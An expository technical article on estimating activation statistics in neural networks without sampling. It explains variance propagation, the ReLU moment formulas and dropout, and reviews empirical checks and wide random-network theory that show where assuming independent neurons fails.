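# Independence approximations when propagating activation statistics through trained neural networks

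## What is being estimated, and where independence is assumed

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) to each sum. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sum is a neuron's pre-activation, and the nonlinear function's output is its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. But if the input is random, such as an image with sensor noise or a string of tokens drawn from some distribution, the output is random too, and one can estimate its average, its spread, or the chance that it crosses some threshold.

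The obvious way to estimate activation statistics is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many randomly drawn inputs and averages the results. The alternative is to describe a layer's activations by a few summary statistics, then use those and the weights to compute the same statistics for the next layer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes one such method as passing an approximate probability distribution through the model, without running it on any actual input. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain stack of the layers just described.) An exact description of a layer's joint distribution is far too large to compute with, so every practical method discards most of it. The methods that need the least computation treat the neurons in a layer as independent. This works well in wide networks with random weights but often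 fails in trained ones.

For a network M with fixed weights and a random input X, every quantity of interest is an expectation E[f(M(X))] for some function f. The expectation is the mean if f returns the output itself, the variance if f returns the squared distance from the mean, and a tail probability if f returns 1 when the output passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) poses the problem for the mean, where a procedure receives the weights and an error tolerance and must return the average output over Gaussian inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) poses it for the tail, where f checks some yes-or-no property of the output.

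### Random inputs, not random weights

Much of the theory of wide networks concerns a problem where the input is fixed and the weights are random. This is a different problem from the one here, though the two look almost the same when written down.

A single neuron with pre-activation z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ shows why the difference matters. Suppose the input is fixed and the weights are drawn independently, each with mean zero and variance s². Over those draws, the variance of z is exactly s²(x₁² + … + xₙ²). If the weights are fixed and the input varies instead, the variance of z is w₁²Var(x₁) + … + wₙ²Var(xₙ) only if the x's are uncorrelated, which nothing in the set-up guarantees. Independence is part of the set-up when the weights are random, but for random inputs it is an empirical claim about the data and how the earlier layers transformed it.

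Wu and colleagues borrow two terms from statistical physics. They call an average over inputs for one particular network "quenched" and an average over the choice of weights "annealed". Their experiments estimate quenched averages, though their use of random weights can obscure this a little. They draw a network, estimate its mean output with the weights fixed, and only then average the squared error over many such draws.

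*Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) treats both the inputs and the parameters as uncertain. It replaces the network with a linear approximation and splits the output covariance into a part due to the inputs, a part due to the parameters, and cross terms between them. For a trained network with known parameters, only the input part remains.

### The statistical terms

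The mean E[X] is the long-run average of X. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that does not depend on units.

The mean and variance of a Gaussian (a bell curve) determine it completely, including its tails. A Gaussian variable has a 2.3% chance of landing more than two standard deviations above its mean, and about a 0.003% chance of landing more than four above. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for every Gaussian. It is much higher for a variable that almost always stays near its mean but occasionally lands far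 from it.

The central limit theorem explains why Gaussians are so common. The sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian, even if the terms are not, as long as no term dominates. Summing n independent copies of a variable divides its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) by n, so the sum of 1,000 independent copies of a variable with kurtosis 9 has kurtosis 3.006. Some versions of the theorem allow weakly dependent terms, but terms that all share a component are not weakly dependent in that sense.

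### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) named the assumption in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, but credited the idea to earlier practice, and in particular to the mathematician Terence Tao. If we have estimates for the probabilities of events A and B and know nothing about how they are related, we estimate the probability of both as the product, and revise it if we find a connection. Similarly, for quantities X and Y, we estimate E[XY] as E[X]E[Y].

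The main example comes from number theory. A random integer up to N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, so assuming independence gives about N/(ln N)² pairs (x, x+2) in which both are prime. Known corrections raise that by about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs (x, x+1), where it is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring integers is even. One cannot tell the good estimate from the bad one by the calculation alone, without noticing how the two numbers are related.

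A small logic circuit in the same paper is closer to a neural network. Its output gate is 1 when exactly one of two AND gates is 1. If we work forward gate by gate and assume each gate's inputs are independent, each AND gate has a 3/8 probability of being 1, and the output has a probability of (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 0.47. Listing all eight inputs gives the exact probability, 2/8, or 0.25. The independent estimate is too high because the AND gates share an input and mostly switch on together.

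For two variables X and Y, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] means only that their covariance is zero, i.e. that they are uncorrelated. Independence is stronger because it requires P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) for every event A defined by X and every event B defined by Y. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with probability 1/3 each and Y = X², then E[XY] = 0 and E[X]E[Y] = 0 × 2/3 = 0, so X and Y are uncorrelated. But X determines Y, and both are zero with probability 1/3, whereas independence would require 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

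Variables that are uncorrelated but not independent can become correlated when they pass through a network's nonlinearity. When X and Y pass through a ReLU, Y is unchanged because it is never negative, while X becomes R, which is 1 when X is 1 and 0 otherwise. Now E[RY] = 1/3 and E[R]E[Y] = 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so R and Y have a covariance of 1/9, although X and Y had none. Jointly Gaussian variables are the exception, because for them uncorrelated does imply independent. In general, as Christiano and colleagues explain, covariance is the second-order member of a family of statistics called cumulants, and for bounded variables independence means that every cumulant mixing X with Y is zero.

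### Where it enters a layer: the variance

Consider a neuron in the middle of a network, with pre-activation z = Σ wⱼaⱼ, where the a's are the activations of the layer before. The mean is no trouble. E[z] = Σ wⱼE[aⱼ] holds however tangled the a's are. The variance is

Var(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ² Var(aⱼ) + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ Cov(aⱼ, aₖ).

Variance propagation, which carries a mean and a variance for each neuron, drops the second sum. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, it keeps 1,000 variances and discards 499,500 distinct covariances. Covariance propagation keeps them all but requires multiplying large matrices at every layer. Mean propagation takes less computation than either and carries only the means, with at most one shared number for spread.

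The discarded sum can be large even when each correlation is tiny. If 1,000 independent activations each have mean 0, variance 1 and weight 1, their weighted sum has variance 1,000 and standard deviation 31.6. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice on a scatter plot, each of the 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 ordered pairs adds 0.01 to the variance. The variance is then 1,000 + 9,990 = 10,990, and the standard deviation is 104.8.

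A threshold of 126.5 is four times the standard deviation computed under independence. If the sum is treated as Gaussian, the independence assumption gives a probability of 0.00003 of exceeding that threshold. But the true standard deviation is 104.8, so the threshold is only 1.21 standard deviations out, and the same Gaussian calculation gives a probability of about 0.11. The independence estimate is too low by a factor of about 3,600.

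Ignoring weak correlations causes larger errors in wider layers, because the number of cross terms grows quadratically with width. The variance of a sum of n unit-variance terms with common correlation ρ is n + n(n − 1)ρ, so at ρ = 0.01 the cross terms contribute more than the individual variances once n exceeds 101.

The signs of the weights matter just as much, though. If the activations are correlated as before but 500 weights are +1 and 500 are −1, the products wⱼwₖ add up to −1,000 over the ordered pairs. The cross terms then contribute −10 and the variance is 990, so the independent estimate is off by 1%. Correlated activations therefore ruin the approximation only when the weights make the cross terms add up instead of mostly cancelling.

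An error in the variance also causes an error in the mean after a ReLU. When the input is a Gaussian with mean zero, the mean of the ReLU's output is 0.399 times the Gaussian's standard deviation. In the example with all weights equal to 1, the neuron's average activation is therefore 41.8, while the estimate that assumes independence is 12.6. The calculation for the next layer then starts from the wrong mean.

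Keeping only the covariances that look important and setting the rest to zero can produce a negative variance. Christiano and colleagues give an example with three variables of variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9, Y and Z have covariance 0.9, and the covariance of X and Z is unknown. The variance of X − 2Y + Z is then 6 − 7.2 + 2Cov(X, Z). Setting Cov(X, Z) to zero gives −1.2, which is impossible, because the two known covariances require Cov(X, Z) to be at least 0.62. Christiano and colleagues prefer the product 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as the default, which gives a variance of 0.42.

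### Where it enters a layer: the shape

Knowing the exact variance of z is not enough to compute the average of a nonlinear function of z, because that average depends on the whole distribution. The usual approach is to assume that z is Gaussian. In the covariance version of their method, Wu and colleagues replace the pre-activations with Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances, then work out how the nonlinearity transforms them.

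Christiano and colleagues defend the choice of a Gaussian on the grounds that it has maximum entropy, which means roughly that it assumes the least beyond a given mean and covariance. They add that it is unclear which way a departure from it would shift the estimate. The other defence is the central limit theorem, which uses independence a second time.

In the 1,000-term sum, every pair of activations can have a correlation of 0.01 because each activation combines a shared variable F with its own independent Gaussian variable, and F supplies 1% of each activation's variance. The independent parts largely cancel in the sum, but the shared part does not. The sum equals 100F plus noise of variance 990, so F accounts for 91% of its variance. Suppose F equals 9.95 on 1% of inputs and −0.1005 on the rest, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the sum is still 10,990 and every covariance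 is unchanged, but the sum is now close to −10 on most inputs and close to 995 on one in a hundred, with a kurtosis of about 82.

| Treatment of the sum | Variance | Chance of exceeding 126.5 | Chance of exceeding 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent terms, Gaussian | 1,000 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| Correlation 0.01, Gaussian | 10,990 | 0.11 | 0.0000009 |
| Correlation 0.01, rare shared ingredient | 10,990 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

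Even when every covariance is correct, the Gaussian estimate is about eleven times too high at the nearer threshold and roughly 11,000 times too low at the farther one. Including the covariances corrects the variance of this sum but not the shape of its distribution.

### Why anyone avoids sampling

Monte Carlo sampling makes none of these assumptions. For any network, its mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by the number of samples. It is therefore the baseline that any other estimate has to beat with the same compute. This baseline is strong for an ordinary average, since 5,000 samples reduce the typical error to 1.4% of the output's standard deviation.

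Reducing the error further by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many runs, and each run takes on the order of n² multiplications per layer of width n. Variance propagation takes about as much computation as two runs, one for the means and one, with squared weights, for the variances. If its error bars are accurate, it saves considerable computation in a system that needs one for every prediction.

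An analytic estimate is also an explicit function of the weights, so one can differentiate it and train on it. Networks normally learn from gradients computed on samples, but those gradients reflect only what appears in the sample. Wu and colleagues point to an event that is very rare and very harmful. Ordinary training may never sample it, in which case it has no effect on the resulting model. A formula for the event's probability would still provide a gradient.

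The case for estimating without samples is strongest for rare events. If an event has probability 10⁻⁷, 100,000 runs will miss it 99% of the time, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around a billion runs. Wu and Hilton note that when a probability is well below one over the number of samples, the sample average is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) argues that such probabilities matter for widely used systems because, with enough use, a rare output is certain to occur eventually. Over a billion queries, an event with probability 10⁻⁷ should happen about a hundred times.

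Christiano and colleagues give another reason, less about efficiency, for estimating from the weights instead of sampling. A sampled average depends only on the network's outputs, however its internals are arranged, so it doesn't explain why the average has the value it does. An estimate computed layer by layer from the weights has to capture the structure responsible for that value, and its errors usually come from a missed connection that someone could look for.

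## Means and variances, one neuron at a time, 1999 to 2019

Between 1999 and 2019, several research groups worked out how to carry a mean and a variance through a network one neuron at a time. They had different purposes but mostly used the same formulas. Frey and Hinton (1999), in *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, studied networks whose units are random variables and which learn to infer the hidden causes of an image. They built nonlinear units by passing Gaussian variables through functions such as the ReLU, so they needed the mean and variance of the outputs. They tried the networks on visual features and handwritten digits. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Unsupervised Variational Bayesian Learning of Nonlinear Models*, used a numerical integration rule at each hidden neuron to handle the nonlinearity in a similar model.

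By the 2010s, researchers had new reasons to propagate means and variances. Dropout, a popular training method, injects random noise into a network, and some researchers wanted to average over that noise without sampling it. Others wanted Bayesian neural networks, where each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value, so that the spread of the predictions reflects how uncertain the weights are. Computer vision groups wanted to compute error bars fast enough for a self-driving car, which can't run its network fifty times on every video frame.

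All of them assumed that neurons were independent, mainly because the memory needed for a covariance matrix grows with the square of a layer's width. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, give this reason for dropping the covariances when the input is an image. Their street scenes measure 360 by 480 pixels. With one number per pixel, or 172,800 in total, the covariance matrix has about 30 billion entries and takes up 119 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Most layers of an image network hold many numbers per location, so their matrices can be larger.

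### One layer, step by step

Suppose the activations entering a layer have means mⱼ and variances vⱼ. A neuron with weights wⱼ and bias b has a pre-activation z with

μ = Σⱼ wⱼmⱼ + b and σ² = Σⱼ wⱼ²vⱼ.

The second formula leaves out the cross terms.

The ReLU comes next. If z is Gaussian, the mean and second moment of its output have exact formulas:

E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ)

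Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The output variance is the second moment minus the squared mean. In *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, Gast and Roth (2018) credit these formulas to Frey and Hinton.

To derive these formulas, we write z = μ + σU, where U is standard normal. Then z is positive exactly when U is greater than −μ/σ, which has probability Φ(μ/σ) and gives the term μΦ(μ/σ) in the mean. The rest of the mean is σ times the integral of uφ(u) from −μ/σ to infinity, which equals φ(μ/σ) because uφ(u) is the derivative of −φ(u). For the second moment, we expand (μ + σU)² into μ² + 2μσU + σ²U² and integrate over the same range. The first two terms give μ²Φ(μ/σ) + 2μσφ(μ/σ), and integrating the third by parts gives σ²Φ(μ/σ) − μσφ(μ/σ). Their sum is the formula above.

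For example, a neuron might have no bias and two incoming activations with means 1.5 and 1, variances 0.75 and 1, and weights 2 and −1. Then μ = 3 − 1 = 2 and σ² = 4 × 0.75 + 1 × 1 = 4, so σ = 2 and μ/σ = 1. With Φ(1) = 0.841 and φ(1) = 0.242, the ReLU's mean output is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.17. The second moment is 8 × 0.841 + 4 × 0.242 = 7.70, and the variance is 7.70 − 2.17² = 3.00. The ReLU raises the mean a little and reduces the variance because it replaces negative values with zero. The next layer uses 2.17 and 3.00 as the mean and variance of this input.

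Some published versions of these formulas contain errors, so they are worth checking before use. Gast and Roth print μ + σ² where the second moment needs μ² + σ². At μ = −3 and σ = 1, their version gives a negative second moment, which is impossible. Postels and colleagues have a wrong sign in the mean and σ in place of σ² in the second moment. *Sampling-free Variational Inference for Neural Networks with Multiplicative Activation Noise* (Schmitt and Roth, 2021) gives both moments correctly.

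Gast and Roth also justify matching means and variances. Among all distributions that treat the neurons as independent Gaussians, the one with the matching means and variances is closest to the layer's true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. This is guaranteed for one layer at a time, not for the whole network, because the calculation at the next layer starts from the approximation. The general name for this procedure is assumed density filtering.

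The independence approximation usually has to be made again at the next layer. Even if the incoming activations are independent, with variances vⱼ, two neurons with weights wⱼ and uⱼ have pre-activations with covariance Σⱼ wⱼuⱼvⱼ, because both neurons receive the same activations. When the incoming variances are equal, this covariance is zero only if the weight vectors are orthogonal. Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018), in *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, point out that random vectors are approximately orthogonal, so the assumption is plausible at least before training.

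### Dropout as a mean-only estimate

During training, dropout sets each activation to zero with a fixed probability, choosing again on each forward pass. After training, the standard practice is to keep every activation but multiply it by the probability that dropout would have kept it, which is equivalent to scaling the weights. Shekhovtsov and colleagues treat this rule as mean propagation, which replaces each noisy activation with its average and runs the network as if there were no noise.

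The weight-scaling rule is exact for a linear layer, but generally not when a ReLU follows. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights +1 and −1, and dropout keeps each input with probability ½. The pre-activation is then +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the ReLU's average output is 0.25. Weight scaling gives ReLU(0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Variance propagation gives the pre-activation a mean of 0 and a variance of ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, and treating it as Gaussian gives a ReLU mean of 0.399 × 0.707 = 0.28. This is much closer to 0.25, though not exact, because a sum of two such terms is far from Gaussian.

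Shekhovtsov and colleagues give a similar example with a smooth nonlinearity. A unit should switch on only when two parts of a car are both present, and each part is present with probability 0.5. Averaging the unit's output over the four combinations of present and absent parts gives 0.26. Feeding the unit the average value of each input instead gives 0.05, the same output as when one part is present and the other is absent.

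Wang and Manning (2013), in *Fast dropout training*, used the Gaussian step to avoid drawing dropout's random choices. A pre-activation is a sum of many terms that dropout keeps or removes independently, so by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian, and one can sample from that Gaussian or integrate over it. They report that training became more stable and about ten times faster. Duvenaud (2013), in *ICML Highlight*, notes that the tenfold speedup holds under certain conditions.

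Assuming independence is justified here for one layer, because the programmer made the random choices independent. But every neuron in the next layer receives the same surviving activations, so from there on independence is again only an assumption.

### Two neurons with the same input

The smallest example of the failure has two ReLU neurons that receive the same standard normal input X, each with weight 1. Mean propagation is wrong even for one of these neurons, because it applies the ReLU to the average input, 0, and gets 0, while the true average output is φ(0) ≈ 0.40.

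Variance propagation is exact for the single neuron because its input X really is Gaussian. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the output has mean 0.399, second moment 0.5, and variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts one of these outputs from the other. The two outputs are always equal, so the difference is always 0 and has variance 0, but variance propagation gives 0.341 + 0.341 ≈ 0.68. If the neuron adds the outputs instead, the sum is twice one output and has variance 4 × 0.341 ≈ 1.36. Variance propagation again gives 0.68, because it squares the weights and so loses their signs.

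| Next neuron computes | True variance | Variance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of the two outputs | 0 | 0.68 |
| Sum of the two outputs | 1.36 | 0.68 |

If a ReLU follows the difference, its output is always 0, but variance propagation gives a mean of 0.399 × √0.68 = 0.33 and a variance of 0.23. This error appears only two layers after an exactly Gaussian input.

If the second neuron receives X with weight −1 instead, at most one of the two neurons is active at a time. The sum of their outputs is then |X|, with variance 0.36, and the difference is X itself, with variance 1. Variance propagation still gives 0.68 for both, which is now too high for the sum and too low for the difference.

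Gast and Roth account for this correlation within a single neuron. A leaky ReLU lets a small fraction c of each negative value through, and they write it as ReLU(z) − c·ReLU(−z). Their variance formula includes the covariance between the two terms, which is easy to compute because the terms are never both nonzero. They ignore covariances between neurons. Later methods include those too, but require more computation.

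### Probabilistic backpropagation

*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) uses the same forward pass to train Bayesian networks. Each weight has its own Gaussian distribution, independent of the other weights. If a weight has mean w and variance s, and the activation it multiplies has mean m and variance v, their product has variance w²v + sm² + sv. Summing these variances over the inputs, then dividing by the number of inputs to keep the scale steady, gives the variance of the pre-activation. The ReLU formulas then give the mean and variance of the activation. At the output, the method computes the probability of the correct answer and uses gradients to update the mean and variance of every weight.

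Probabilistic backpropagation was compared with ordinary backpropagation and an earlier Bayesian method that relies on sampling, on ten regression datasets. The networks had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, or 100 for the two largest datasets. Probabilistic backpropagation had the lowest test error on six of the ten datasets. On a dataset of Boston house prices, it took 13 seconds, compared with 677 for ordinary backpropagation and 1,035 for the sampling method.

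Those timings make probabilistic backpropagation look faster than it is. The two slower methods had to run 30 times to find good settings, while probabilistic backpropagation has no such settings to tune and ran once. On the largest dataset, ordinary backpropagation took 65,131 seconds for all 30 runs, or about 2,200 per run, and probabilistic backpropagation took 6,119. A single run of probabilistic backpropagation was therefore probably about three times slower. Schmitt and Roth's count of operations is consistent with this, since random weights add two matrix multiplications to the one a layer already needs.

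These experiments also hardly test the independence assumption. With a fixed input and independent weights, the pre-activations in the first hidden layer are independent because no two neurons share a weight. Their ReLU outputs are independent too, so with one hidden layer the output mean and variance are exact for the chosen weight distributions. The neglected correlations first appear in a second hidden layer, where neurons receive the same random activations. Hernández-Lobato and Adams trained networks with up to four hidden layers, and usually got their best results with two, but for these comparisons they reported prediction errors, not variances.

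An active learning experiment tested the variances indirectly. It started with 20 labelled examples and repeatedly labelled the one with the largest predicted variance. On the Boston data this gave a final error of 5.48, against 6.72 when examples were picked at random. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as the reference, gave 5.16 with examples picked by variance and 5.75 with random ones. The variances were therefore useful for choosing examples, but that choice depends only on which variance is largest and would be the same if every variance were ten times too small. The networks also had only one hidden layer.

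### Training a network through the approximation

Gast and Roth kept the weights fixed and made the input random. They assumed that each input value carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01, and replaced each layer with a version that takes in and outputs means and variances. This added no weights to the network. They acknowledged that a layer's true output distribution can be complicated and is "not necessarily independent anymore".

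Their main test used FlowNet, a network that estimates how each pixel moves between two video frames. The ordinary network processed 106 frames a second and the version with variances processed 38. A version with dropout and 30 samples per prediction processed 3. On one set of rendered film scenes, the average error in the estimated motion was 4.58 pixels for the ordinary network, 4.56 with dropout and 4.39 with variances. The average log likelihood, which is higher when the predicted distribution puts more weight on the true answer, was −7.1 with dropout and −3.9 with variances.

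Carrying variances through every layer did not always improve results. Gast and Roth also tried a design that takes less computation, in which only the last layer outputs a distribution. On the film scenes, its log likelihood was −6.9, clearly worse than the full method's. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it classified 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 91.5% for the full method, and its class probabilities were also better.

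None of this tests whether the variances are right. Gast and Roth trained the network with the approximation in place, so training could adjust the weights until the computed variances matched the errors, whatever the true variance of each neuron was. They found a strong relationship between the predicted uncertainty and the actual error, but they did not make the comparison that matters for a network somebody else has already trained, which is between the predicted uncertainty and the spread of that same network's outputs when the noise is sampled.

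### Checking against samples, layer by layer

Shekhovtsov and colleagues made that comparison on a trained LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and a CIFAR-10 network with nine convolutional layers, which compute each output from a small patch of the input, using the same weights everywhere. They injected noise, ran 1,000 samples, and recorded the mean and standard deviation of every unit in every layer. The table below gives the figures just before the final class probabilities. Errors in the mean are in units of the average sampled standard deviation.

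| Network and noise | Error in mean, mean propagation | Error in mean, variance propagation | Estimated standard deviation ÷ sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, input noise of variance 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| LeNet, input noise of variance 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| LeNet, dropout of 20% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 network, input noise of variance 0.01 | 2.59 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 network, dropout of 20% | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

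Variance propagation estimated the mean more accurately than mean propagation in every row, and much more accurately for LeNet. With the stronger input noise, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and the sampled class probabilities fell from 5.09 to 0.07. This is a good result for a shallow network and an average output, given how little compute the method needs.

The estimates for the deeper network went badly wrong after the first convolutional layer. At that layer the estimated standard deviation was exactly right, as it should be, because the noise on different pixels was independent. It was 0.59 of the sampled value after the second layer, 0.37 after the third, 0.26 after the fifth, 0.11 after the seventh and 0.07 after the ninth, where the estimated variance was about 200 times too small. Shekhovtsov and colleagues blame the convolutional layers, "where we ignored dependencies".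 They infer that the inputs to those layers are positively correlated on average, so leaving out the cross terms makes the estimated variance too small.

The estimates lost much less accuracy under dropout, even in the deep network. Dropout adds new independent noise at successive layers, and Shekhovtsov and colleagues suggest that this noise outweighs the noise from earlier layers. The approximation therefore works best where much of the randomness is independent by design. Noise that enters once at the input and passes through nine trained layers is the harder case, and it is closer to the situation where the input itself is random.

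### What the researchers said about the missing correlations

Postels and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall in a larger network when they tried to reproduce the uncertainty from dropout sampling without the sampling. Their largest test used Bayesian SegNet, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and has dropout after its four central encoder and decoder blocks. Maps of the estimated uncertainty looked much like maps from 50 samples, with high values along the edges of objects. But the average difference between the estimated and sampled variances was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. If the estimate was too low nearly everywhere, it averaged about a sixteenth of the sampled variance.

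They had expected an underestimate, which they say follows from assuming a diagonal covariance matrix (one with only the variances in it), but its size surprised them. They attribute the size to the distance between the last dropout layer and the output. Because the maps look similar, they conclude that the missing terms "primarily act as a variance bias", meaning that leaving them out changes the scale of the uncertainty more than its pattern. In support, they show that the share of mislabelled pixels rises with estimated uncertainty in much the same way for both methods. But that comparison ranks the pixels by uncertainty, which removes the scale. It supports using the estimate to decide which pixels to distrust, but not to say how likely an error of a given size is.

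The 93.7% probably includes some error from linearization as well as from the independence assumption. The equations that Postels and colleagues cite for this test replace each nonlinearity with its tangent line at the mean, so a ReLU passes the whole variance if the mean is positive and none of it otherwise. Postels and colleagues derive the Gaussian formulas as an improvement and leave the effect of correlations on the means to future work.

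A weak point in their argument for dropping the covariances is that each convolution adds up neighbouring activations, which are the correlated ones. Because a convolution mixes only neighbouring locations, most of the covariance matrix is still close to zero after a few layers, as they show for a small network trained on CIFAR-10. But the near-zero entries belong mostly to distant pairs that no neuron in the next layer combines. For fully connected layers, where every neuron takes every activation as input, they say the full covariance is necessary, and they used it in their tests on small regression datasets.

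They got closer agreement on a network that estimates depth from a single photograph, where they put one dropout layer directly before the last convolution. Each output is one nonlinearity applied to a weighted sum of independently dropped activations, so there are no correlations to neglect. The gap between the two estimates shrank as the number of samples grew but did not reach zero, which they attribute to the final nonlinearity.

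Two years later, Schmitt and Roth explicitly assume that the correlation between the outputs of a linear or convolutional layer "can be neglected". Their reason is also that computation would otherwise grow with the square of the layer's width. They say that independent noise on the activations reduces the correlation but that it "will generally be non-zero", and they rely on earlier experiments in which Bayesian networks kept most of their predictive performance even though they ignored correlations. They trained large image classifiers, including on ImageNet, and report well-calibrated uncertainty and better accuracy than ordinary networks. Like FlowNet, these networks learned their weights with the approximation already in place.

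## Why independence works in wide random networks, 2016 to 2022

Gast, Roth and the others assumed independence mostly to save memory. In the same years, physicists and machine learning theorists studied wide networks whose weights are still random, where the assumption is close to true. Their mean-field theory averages over random draws of the weights for a fixed input, so applying it to fixed weights and random inputs requires a further step.

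### Following one input, then two

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, considered layers of n neurons with independent Gaussian weights of mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, and biases of variance σ_b². A pre-activation is then a sum of n small terms, each a random weight times an activation from the previous layer. Because the layer's weights are independent of those activations, the terms are uncorrelated no matter how the activations depend on each other, and their sum is close to Gaussian when n is large.

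A Gaussian with mean zero needs only a variance to describe it. If q(ℓ) is the mean square of the pre-activations in layer ℓ for one input, g is the nonlinearity and U is standard normal, then

q(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[g(√q(ℓ) · U)²] + σ_b².

For two inputs a and b, the covariance of a neuron's two pre-activations follows a similar recursion:

q_ab(ℓ+1) = σ_w² E[g(u_a) g(u_b)] + σ_b².

Here u_a and u_b are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances q_a(ℓ) and q_b(ℓ), and covariance q_ab(ℓ). The correlation between the two inputs at layer ℓ is c = q_ab(ℓ) / √(q_a(ℓ) q_b(ℓ)).

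Both recursions have simple solutions for a ReLU. The ReLU removes half of the mean square, so σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0 keep q constant. The correlation becomes

c(ℓ+1) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π, with c = c(ℓ).

Two inputs that start with correlation 0 have correlation 1/π = 0.32 one layer later, then 0.49, then 0.60.

Poole and colleagues found that the recursions closely matched individual tanh networks of width 1,000, without averaging over networks. This works because averaging over the neurons in a wide layer gives nearly the same result as averaging over the weights. The mean square settled within about 4 layers and the correlation within about 20.

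Whether two nearby inputs move together or apart depends on χ = σ_w² E[g′(√q · U)²], where g′ is the slope of the nonlinearity and q has reached its settled value. Each layer multiplies a small squared distance between the inputs by χ, so they converge if χ is below 1 and separate if it is above 1. The boundary at χ = 1 is called the edge of chaos, and for a ReLU it lies at σ_w² = 2. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that below the boundary the difference fades over about −1/ln χ layers, or 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9. They found that networks were trainable only if their depth was not much larger than this scale, so very deep networks have to be initialized close to the edge of chaos.

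### The Gaussian-process limit

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as its width grows, meaning that its outputs on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended this to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. The covariance of the process follows the recursion that Poole and colleagues had found.

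The case for independence is strongest when the input is fixed and the weights are random. Over draws of the weights, the pre-activations of two neurons in the same layer have zero covariance, even though both neurons receive the same activations. In the infinite-width limit the pre-activations are also jointly Gaussian, so they are independent.

The limit also seemed relevant to networks used in practice. On two standard image datasets, Lee and colleagues found that trained networks approached the accuracy of the corresponding Gaussian process as they got wider, though the Gaussian process was usually more accurate. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggests that finite networks in the literature may be very close to the limit. However, similar accuracy doesn't show that a trained network's neurons are independent, since two models can make equally good predictions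 with very different hidden layers.

### Depth divided by width

Real layers have finite width, and Hanin (2022) analyzes random networks of this kind in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*. Given the activations of one layer, the pre-activations of the next are exactly independent Gaussians at any width, because the new weights are independent and Gaussian. They all have the same variance, σ_b² plus σ_w² times the average squared activation of the previous layer. That average is over only n neurons, so it varies between draws of the weights. When it is unusually high, pre-activations throughout the next layer tend to be large in magnitude, so the neurons are not independent across draws, although they are uncorrelated.

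The effect accumulates with depth. For a ReLU with σ_w² = 2, if the pre-activations in one layer have variance s, the variance in the next layer is an average of n terms, each with mean s and variance 5s². Each layer therefore multiplies the mean square of the shared variance by 1 + 5/n, and after L hidden layers the kurtosis of an output is 3(1 + 5/n)^L. At width 256, the kurtosis is 3.24 with 4 hidden layers, close to the Gaussian value of 3, and 10.3 with 64 hidden layers. With 64 hidden layers of width 64, it is about 370.

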